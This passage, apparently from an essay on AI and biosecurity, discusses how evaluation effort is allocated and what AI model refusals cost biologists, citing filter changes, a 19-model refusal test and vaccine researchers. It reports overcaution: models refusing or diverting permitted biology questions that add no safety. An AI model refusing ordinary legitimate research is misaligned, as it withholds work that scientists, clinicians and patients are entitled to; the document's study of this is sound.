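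Researchers have limited working time, so Connell's account describes a plausible way for displacement to happen. But it is one person's disputed account, and it concerns catastrophic biology rather than AI. Comparing the centre's publications before and after 2016 would help to test it.

Some tests of AI models may also take effort away from others. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, a commentary on Denmark's official assessment of biological threats, Sørensen (2026) worries that most evaluation effort goes to untrained attackers because that case is the easiest to measure. The assessment expects AI to give limited help to people without a professional background and significant help to competent people. Sørensen would put more effort into measuring how much AI helps trained scientists.

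The capacity to run wet-lab trials seems to be limited, given the shortage of organisers that Righetti described. A team that spends a year on a trial with novices cannot spend that year on one with experts. Wet-lab trials with experts are lacking, but they have not declined, because nobody was running them before.

### What refusals cost biologists

Legitimate biologists can identify specific work that the safeguards delayed. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's broad biology filter, which diverted questions to the weaker Opus 5, would frustrate many users. On 7 August 2026 the company introduced a narrower filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests.

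Most of the benefit went to patients, students and clinicians. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published later that month, confirmed the limit and said the company was working with the US government to set up an access programme for its strongest class of models.

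Nigeria's government called for a vaccine against Lassa fever. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a scientist working on one accepts that safeguards are important but asks what happens when they also restrict research meant to prevent disease. Access programmes may help a well-known American laboratory sooner than one in Nigeria. Sørensen gives a more ordinary example, a plasmid-design program that can no longer use a frontier model. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also notes that some companies' policies slow public access to AI agents that operate biological tools.

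Some refusals seem to add no safety. A May 2026 test gave 19 frontier models the same 141 biology prompts, written in sets of three that kept the task similar and changed only the level of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones, but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at telling them apart than earlier versions of Claude, and no better at catching the risky ones.

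Better filters could remove that kind of waste, but some research would still be useful for both medicine and misuse. Anthropic's examples of valuable work include live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. One of its five misuse cases, a catalogue of venom toxins, also had the stated aim of finding medicines. The people Anthropic stopped were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), so checking that a user is a scientist would not have been enough.

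Nobody appears to have estimated how much research AI companies' refusals have delayed. A biologist whom one company turns away can often use another's model, which reduces both the harm to science and the protection against misuse.
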